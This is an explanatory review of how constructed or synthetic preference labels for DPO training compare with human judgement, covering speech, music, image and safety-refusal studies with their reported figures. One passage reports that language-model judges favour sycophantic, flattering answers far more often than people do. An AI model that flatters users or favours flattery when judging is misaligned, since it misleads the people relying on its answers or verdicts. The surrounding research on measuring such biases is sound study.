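A fall in the chosen output's probability matters only if worse outputs become more likely instead. A synthesiser can read a sentence correctly in many ways, with slightly different pauses and intonation. If one correct recording becomes less likely while other correct ones become more likely, users are no worse off.

The fall can even be desirable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs where the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. The label is right, but making the chosen answer more likely would make the model worse. The same could happen when a developer builds pairs with an inexpensive synthesiser and uses them to train a better one.

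*AlphaPO* (2025) argues that a moderate fall in the probability of the chosen answers can help a model produce more varied answers and cope better with new prompts, while a large fall does harm. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links the effect to the kind of skill being trained. General instruction-following has many acceptable answers, so learning it tends to spread probability over more outputs, and the chosen ones lose some of theirs. Factual questions have few right answers, and models did better on them when training concentrated probability instead. By that reasoning, a fall should be more worrying for the pronunciation of "bass" or the agreement of an adjective than for the style of a story.

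A developer can find out where the probability went by generating new outputs during training and measuring the target attribute. If the share of recordings with the correct "bass" rises from 30% to 90%, it doesn't matter that one particular correct recording has become less likely. If the synthesiser skips the word instead, the developer should stop the run, however large the margin.

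## Checking constructed labels against human judgement

A constructed label records which output the maker of a pair meant to be better. People who compare the two outputs may disagree with the label, because they respond to everything that differs between them. The panel that screened ASAP's spoiled pictures discarded more than half of the pairs. Listeners who checked 1,000 INTP pairs, which were labelled by word error rate, preferred the chosen recording in only 72% of them. Constructed labels can mislead in four ways: the edit changes too much, the outputs carry a trace of their source, people don't want more of the target attribute, or training damages a quality that no pair varied.

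### When the edit changes more than the target

A language model that rewrites an answer to change one attribute often changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting the answer twice and comparing the two rewrites.

The method was developed to measure how strongly reward models respond to an attribute. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its reward. Typos were added only to the reviews that started with a vowel, so the two properties were correlated. The table shows what happened to one review.

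| Version | Opening words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | −7.6 |
| Rewritten to start with a consonant | "Great to see some" | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again to start with a vowel | "It was great to see some" | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. But GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, had also corrected the typos. Neither rewrite contains typos, so comparing them gives the right answer, which is zero. Write $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ for one that lacks it, and $R$ for the reward. For an original that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

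$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

averaged over many answers. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

A developer can build preference pairs the same way, by pairing the two rewrites and leaving out the original, so that the editor's habits appear in both outputs and cancel out. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Reber and colleagues measured reward models and didn't train a generator on such pairs, so the benefit for DPO is an inference.

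The method assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and don't interact with the target attribute in the reward. Broad attributes often violate the first assumption. For example, an editor usually adds sentences to make an answer more helpful and removes them to make it less helpful, so the more helpful version stays longer however many times the editor rewrites the answer. The developer then has to match the lengths separately.

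Rewriting twice also shows whether an editor has side effects. If the editor changed only the target attribute, changing that attribute back would restore the original rewards. When Reber and colleagues did this with the sentiment of a set of chatbot answers, the rewards did not return to their original distribution.

### When the source leaves a trace

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six language models with DPO to refuse harmful requests. They used the same 10,000 prompts each time but varied the source of the two answers. The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got an answer GPT-4o judged fully harmful.

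| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| People's choice in an existing dataset | The model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| People's choice in an existing dataset | The answer they rejected | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 |

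A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the third and fifth rows. The model's own answers gave the safest results. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier also separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences in style instead of learning to refuse.

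Removing the obvious differences between paired answers didn't come close to solving the problem. One set of pairs with human-chosen answers gave a harmful answer rate of 51% before any changes. The rate was 49% after matching the average length of the two answers, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after pairing only answers of equal relevance. With 100 test requests, differences of this size could be chance.

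The trace of the source is probably only part of the explanation. In the first two rows, nobody checked that the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one, so some pairs may contain two safe answers. The third and fifth rows are more comparable because a reward model ranked the answers in both. In that comparison, the advantage of using the model's own answers is only 2 to 14 points.

The best protection against unintended differences within a pair is to take both outputs from the same generator and process them the same way. To check for any that remain in the "bass" pairs, a developer could cut the word out of both recordings and train a small classifier on the rest. If it identifies the rejected recording in new pairs clearly more than half the time, something else differs systematically, such as a click or a change of pace. Leaving the word in would make the test less useful, because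 the target attribute alone should be enough to separate a good pair.

### When people don't want more of the attribute

A label that always favours more detail or more expression is wrong wherever people prefer less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with RATE's procedure, using pairs of answers that differ in one attribute. Language-model judges preferred the more sycophantic answer, the one that flatters the user or agrees too readily, about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. A developer who always labelled the sycophantic answer as chosen would be wrong about half the time, and a model judge would usually confirm the wrong labels. Models and people disagreed most about vague answers and jargon, in more than half of cases.

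Preferences also vary with context. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a music generator on pairs they selected with automatic metrics. Listeners then compared its music with the original generator's on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour the trained version. The average was 0.22 across all genres, but 0.63 for funk and 0.14 for rock. The uncertainty for rock was ±0.19, so training may not have improved the rock music.

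A small study before building the dataset can show how much of an attribute people want. For example, a developer could write short, medium and long answers to 50 questions from several fields and ask raters to compare all three pairs for each question. At 70 cents a comparison, one judgement on each of the 150 pairs would cost $105. If people prefer the medium answers, those become the chosen outputs and the short and long ones become the rejected outputs. If the preferred length differs between fields, the labels should differ too.

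Human judgements can also be confounded. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of model judges for speech, 15 listeners gave 449 verdicts on 60 pairs of clips that differed in loudness, richness of content or emotion. Their answers helped separate the model judges' biases from preferences that people share. But changes in loudness stood out to the listeners too, although a louder clip is not better speech. A listening test should therefore play both recordings at the same volume, unless loudness is the target.

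### When training damages something else

If an attribute never differs within a pair, DPO gets no training signal to preserve it. Ranking outputs by a single metric can be worse, because the outputs that rank higher may be poor in another quality.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, compare three metrics for building preference pairs in *Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction*. Their model, which extracts one person's voice from a recording of several people talking, produced 16 outputs for each recording. They ranked the same outputs by each metric to make three sets of preference pairs. DNSMOS predicts how good speech sounds, with higher scores for better sound. WavLM similarity compares a speech model's internal representations of the output and of a clean recording of the same speaker. The table shows the best reported setting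 for each metric.

| Metric used to rank outputs | Word error rate (%) | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.9 | 3.121 |
| DNSMOS | 16.1 | 3.257 |
| Word error rate | 13.1 | 3.110 |
| WavLM similarity | 12.3 | 3.122 |

Ranking by DNSMOS raised the DNSMOS score but made the speech harder to understand. After two more rounds of training, the word error rate had risen to 31.6%, but the DNSMOS score, at 3.222, was still above its starting value. Peng and colleagues found that the model had removed low frequencies and the short bursts of sound in consonants, apparently because the metric scores them as distortion.

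They recommend WavLM similarity, but the evidence for it is thin. They tried 15 combinations of $\beta$ and training length with it, and only one clearly improved on the original 12.9%. They also used only automatic metrics, so it isn't clear whether listeners would notice the improvement.

A stricter selection rule gives some protection. In *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built about 80,000 pairs for repairing damaged recordings. They kept a pair only if the chosen recording scored higher on sound quality, signal quality, content and similarity to the speaker's voice. After DPO, one of their generators' scores rose from 4.01 to 4.67 for predicted listening quality, from 0.812 to 0.830 for content and from 0.918 to 0.924 for voice similarity. But pairs like these differ in at least four attributes, so they lose the main advantage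 of controlled variation.

The rule also protects only the qualities someone measures. When Ziv and colleagues selected music only by how well it matched its description, the typical tempo variation within a clip rose from 7.77 to 8.40 beats per minute. Adding metrics for production quality and musical coherence reduced it to 6.00.

For constructed pairs, it is simpler to vary one attribute in each pair, measure many other qualities after training, and add pairs for any that decline. For instance, if training on "bass" pairs flattens the intonation, the developer can add pairs with the same words but different intonation.

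### Direct comparisons with human labels

Ziv and colleagues also compared their metrics directly with human labels. They had people label 32,000 pairs of music clips, then used the metrics to build 32,000 pairs from the same pool. In the metric-built pairs, the chosen clip had to be better on all three metrics, with a lead among the largest 5% of differences on at least one and above the median on the others. The table shows the results of DPO on each set.

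| Training pairs | Production quality | Enjoyment | Match to description | Fréchet audio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 human-labelled | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 metric-made | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 metric-made, from a larger pool | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

(Lower is better for Fréchet audio distance only.)

Ziv and colleagues found no advantage from human labels. But two of the four measures in the table, production quality and match to the description, were also used to select the metric-made pairs. The human-labelled pairs did slightly better on the other two. No listeners compared the two versions, so the experiment shows that metrics can replace raters when the results are scored by metrics, but not that people would like the results equally well.

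More is Less contains a similar comparison. On all six models, pairs of each model's own answers ranked by a reward model led to fewer harmful answers than human-labelled pairs did. However, the human-labelled answers came from other models, so the comparison mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the source of the answers.

In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested another kind of supervision, in which the expert is a source of speech, either recordings of people reading or the output of a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS. The expert's speech was always the chosen output, and the rejected output was the same script read by the synthesiser being trained. The source therefore determined the label, without a rater comparing the two.

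Vu and colleagues trained two synthesisers with four losses, including DPO and APO-zero. The table shows word error rates on one of their two test sets.

| Synthesiser and loss | Before training (%) | Real recordings as chosen (%) | Qwen3-TTS speech as chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, DPO | 3.87 | 4.59 | 3.27 |
| CosyVoice, APO-zero | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.32 |
| GPT-SoVITS, DPO | 9.50 | 18.12 | 7.54 |
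| GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero | 9.50 | 11.78 | 6.73 |

Expert speech helped in some settings and did harm in others. Qwen3-TTS speech reduced errors in all four rows, while real recordings increased them in three. On the second test set, Qwen3-TTS speech still helped CosyVoice but made GPT-SoVITS slightly worse with most of the loss functions.

This may be partly because a synthesiser has to convert the expert's speech into its own audio tokens before learning from it. For CosyVoice, this conversion removed most of the real recordings' advantage in clarity but raised the error rate of the Qwen3-TTS speech only from 2.7% to 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem in their work on damaged speech, where always choosing the clean original made the model collapse.

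Vu and colleagues also tried introducing the expert's recordings gradually. In the first phase, the synthesiser completed each chosen recording from the expert's opening tokens, and the second phase used the full expert recordings. With DPO on real recordings, this lowered the GPT-SoVITS error rate from 18.12% to 9.50%, the same as before any training. With Qwen3-TTS speech, it raised CosyVoice's error rate from 3.27% to 4.27%. The probability of the expert's recordings predicted these results poorly. It fell when CosyVoice trained directly on Qwen3-TTS speech with DPO, even though CosyVoice's own speech became clearer.

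None of these experiments tests controlled variation. The music comparison, the one in More is Less and the results of CAPS against HelpSteer3 all test ranking by a metric or reward model. The expert speech study tests labels based on the source of each recording, and the recordings can differ in timing, intonation and sound quality at once. The closest tests of controlled variation come from DLMA, where pairs made with contrasting prompts did better than human-labelled pairs, and RealAlign, where edited photographs did about as well as a far larger human-labelled set. But in both comparisons, the outputs differed as well as the labels.

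A clean test would have raters compare the constructed pairs without knowing which output was altered. The developer would then train one model on the raters' labels and another on the constructed labels. Because both models would train on the same outputs, any difference between them would come from the labels alone.

### Correcting many labels with a few

A developer who can afford some human labels can combine them with synthetic ones. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how far the synthetic labels distort the DPO loss, then subtracts the estimated distortion.

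Suppose there are $N$ pairs of pictures, and people have labelled a random sample of $n$ of them. For pair $i$, let $z_i$ be the human label, which is 1 if people prefer the second picture and 0 if they prefer the first. Let $\hat{z}_i$ be the synthetic label from an AI judge, which labels every pair, including those that people have labelled. If $\ell_i(z)$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ with label $z$, the corrected loss is

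$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell_i(\hat{z}_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell_i(z_i) - \ell_i(\hat{z}_i)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss over all the pairs with the judge's labels, say 0.60. The second term is the difference between the average loss with human labels and with the judge's labels, using only the human-labelled pairs. If those averages are 0.66 and 0.58, the judge's labels make the loss look 0.08 too low. Adding this difference to the first term gives a corrected loss of 0.68.

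The correction works because the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. With the judge's labels, the average loss on the sample has the same expected value as the average loss over all pairs, so the 0.60 and the 0.58 cancel in expectation and leave the loss with human labels. This holds however bad the judge is, although a bad judge only adds noise.

The same formula is equivalent to giving each human-labelled pair an adjusted label:

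$$\hat{w}_i = \hat{z}_i + \frac{N}{n}\,(z_i - \hat{z}_i)$$

If people label a quarter of the pairs, $N/n$ is 4. When the human label matches the judge's, the label stays the same. When the judge's label is 0 and the human label is 1, the adjusted label is 4, because the pair also has to account for similar mistakes that nobody checked. On average, people check one of every four pairs that the judge wrongly labels 0. The labels for four such pairs are then 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 1, the correct label.

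These adjusted labels also produce large updates to the policy. An ordinary pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. A pair with a label of 4 starts with a weight of 3.5, which never falls below 3. If people had checked only 2% of the pairs, $N/n$ would be 50, and a few disagreements could dominate training.

Pham and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of pictures. People labelled 1,250 of them, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both pictures and text, supplied synthetic labels for the other 3,750. The model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. The table gives scores on PickScore and HPSv2, an earlier version of HPSv3.

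| Training | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 HPSv2 | SDXL PickScore | SDXL HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 27.76 | 22.57 | 28.34 |
| DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 27.79 | 22.84 | 28.76 |
| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic labels | 21.71 | 27.39 | 22.61 | 28.71 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic labels | 21.91 | 27.80 | 22.83 | 28.76 |

DeDPO with a quarter of the human labels matched DPO with all of them. Simply mixing human and synthetic labels worked less well, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it was worse than leaving the synthetic labels out. DeDPO still did better than DPO when there was far more synthetic data. With the human labels held at about 1,200 and 98,000 synthetic ones added, PickScore for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 21.89 with DeDPO and 21.69 with DPO.

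Pham and colleagues' test with a worse judge, CLIP, suggests some caution about these small differences. CLIP agreed with people only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, so its labels should add nothing to the 1,250 human ones. On SDXL, PickScore stayed at 22.57, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it rose from 21.76 to 21.90, about as much as with the good judge. Some of DeDPO's gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 must come from something other than better labels, such as the extra pictures or chance variation between training runs. No people rated the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred DeDPO's pictures to those from fully human-labelled DPO about 57% of the time, and preferred the DPO pictures 27% to 31% of the time.

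The estimator could also correct constructed labels, using the maker's intention instead of the judge's verdict. Raters would check a random sample of pairs, and each pair where they disagreed with the constructed label would get an adjusted one. If raters can check only a few pairs, it is safer to use the sample to estimate the error rate. With 200 pairs and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to fix the recipe. Checking each kind of edit separately would show which kind is failing.

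### Choosing which pairs people see

Human labels help more on some pairs than on others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model. Training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the project's tens of millions of pairs, and their work guided the automatic selection of the rest.

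Several methods try to choose the pairs for raters automatically. Comparing an excellent output with a terrible one reveals little, since almost everyone would choose the same one. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow from Swiss tournaments, in which players with similar records meet in each round. Their method also estimates how much each comparison would reveal, and it did better than random pairing and the other methods they tried when the budget was small.

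Miranda and colleagues' HyPER divides comparisons between people and a model. It predicts how good a reward model each mixture of labels would produce and picks the mixture with the best prediction. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that they tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several answers, but not on training a generator. The newer study trains a generator with DPO, spending a limited budget on selected comparisons and having an AI label the others. It also models several groups of users with different preferences, so the choice of pairs affects how accurately the training data represent each group.

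In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider how to split a budget between correct answers and comparisons of AI-generated ones. Their method learns the split from the data, and they prove that its estimates remain robust when the models it relies on are poor. The method is designed for statistical estimation, so it doesn't directly show how to train a better generator.

Researchers can also use a few human labels to decide which metrics to trust. Huo and colleagues rejected one measure of emotional similarity because language experts found it unreliable on speech in the target language. They also rejected a measure that compared the pattern of speech and pauses because it added nothing to a simple measure of duration.

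Selecting the most informative pairs conflicts with the random sample that DeDPO needs. If raters mostly see difficult pairs, the judge will look less accurate than it is. The developer can correct for this by weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a difficult pair with a 50% chance would count twice and an easy one with a 10% chance would count ten times. Pham and colleagues found little benefit from weights that vary between pairs, and they usually sampled at random. For constructed pairs, a reasonable compromise is to send raters a random sample to measure the error rate, plus a separate batch of pairs where a judge disagrees with the constructed label to find out what is going wrong.

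### What an evaluation needs

People need to judge new outputs from the trained generator, because success on the training pairs or on the metrics used to build them can be misleading. Ziv and colleagues' smaller trained music generator scored 8.10 for production quality, well above the 7.17 scored by MusicGen, a competing system. Listeners preferred its sound quality but showed no clear overall preference. Its overall wins exceeded its losses by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 12 points. The study used 100 descriptions and five listeners per pair of clips, and halving the uncertainty would take roughly four times as many descriptions.

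The comparison should include the generator as it was before training. Otherwise, a result like the drop in the GPT-SoVITS error rate from 18.12% to 9.50% would look like a large improvement when it only undid earlier damage.

Raters should also score attributes that the pairs didn't target. In the study of emphasis by Chen and colleagues, listeners reported misplaced emphasis at a rate of 32% after DPO, about the same as before. A test of emphasis strength alone would have missed this. For the "bass" pairs, listeners should hear other words with two pronunciations, such as "lead" and "tear", and ordinary sentences without such words. They should also rate the voice, pace and sound quality that the pairs held fixed.

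People can't score everything, so most evaluations also need a judge or metric, which should not be the one that built the pairs. Even two independent scorers can disagree widely. In More is Less, a keyword test counted 90% of harmful requests to one version of Mistral 7B trained on human-labelled pairs as successful attacks, while GPT-4o counted 4%. The keyword test looks for standard refusal phrases, so it counts a harmless answer without one as a successful attack. Changing the judge doesn't remove biases that many models share, such as a preference for flattery, so the developer should compare a sample of the new judge's verdicts with people's before relying on it.
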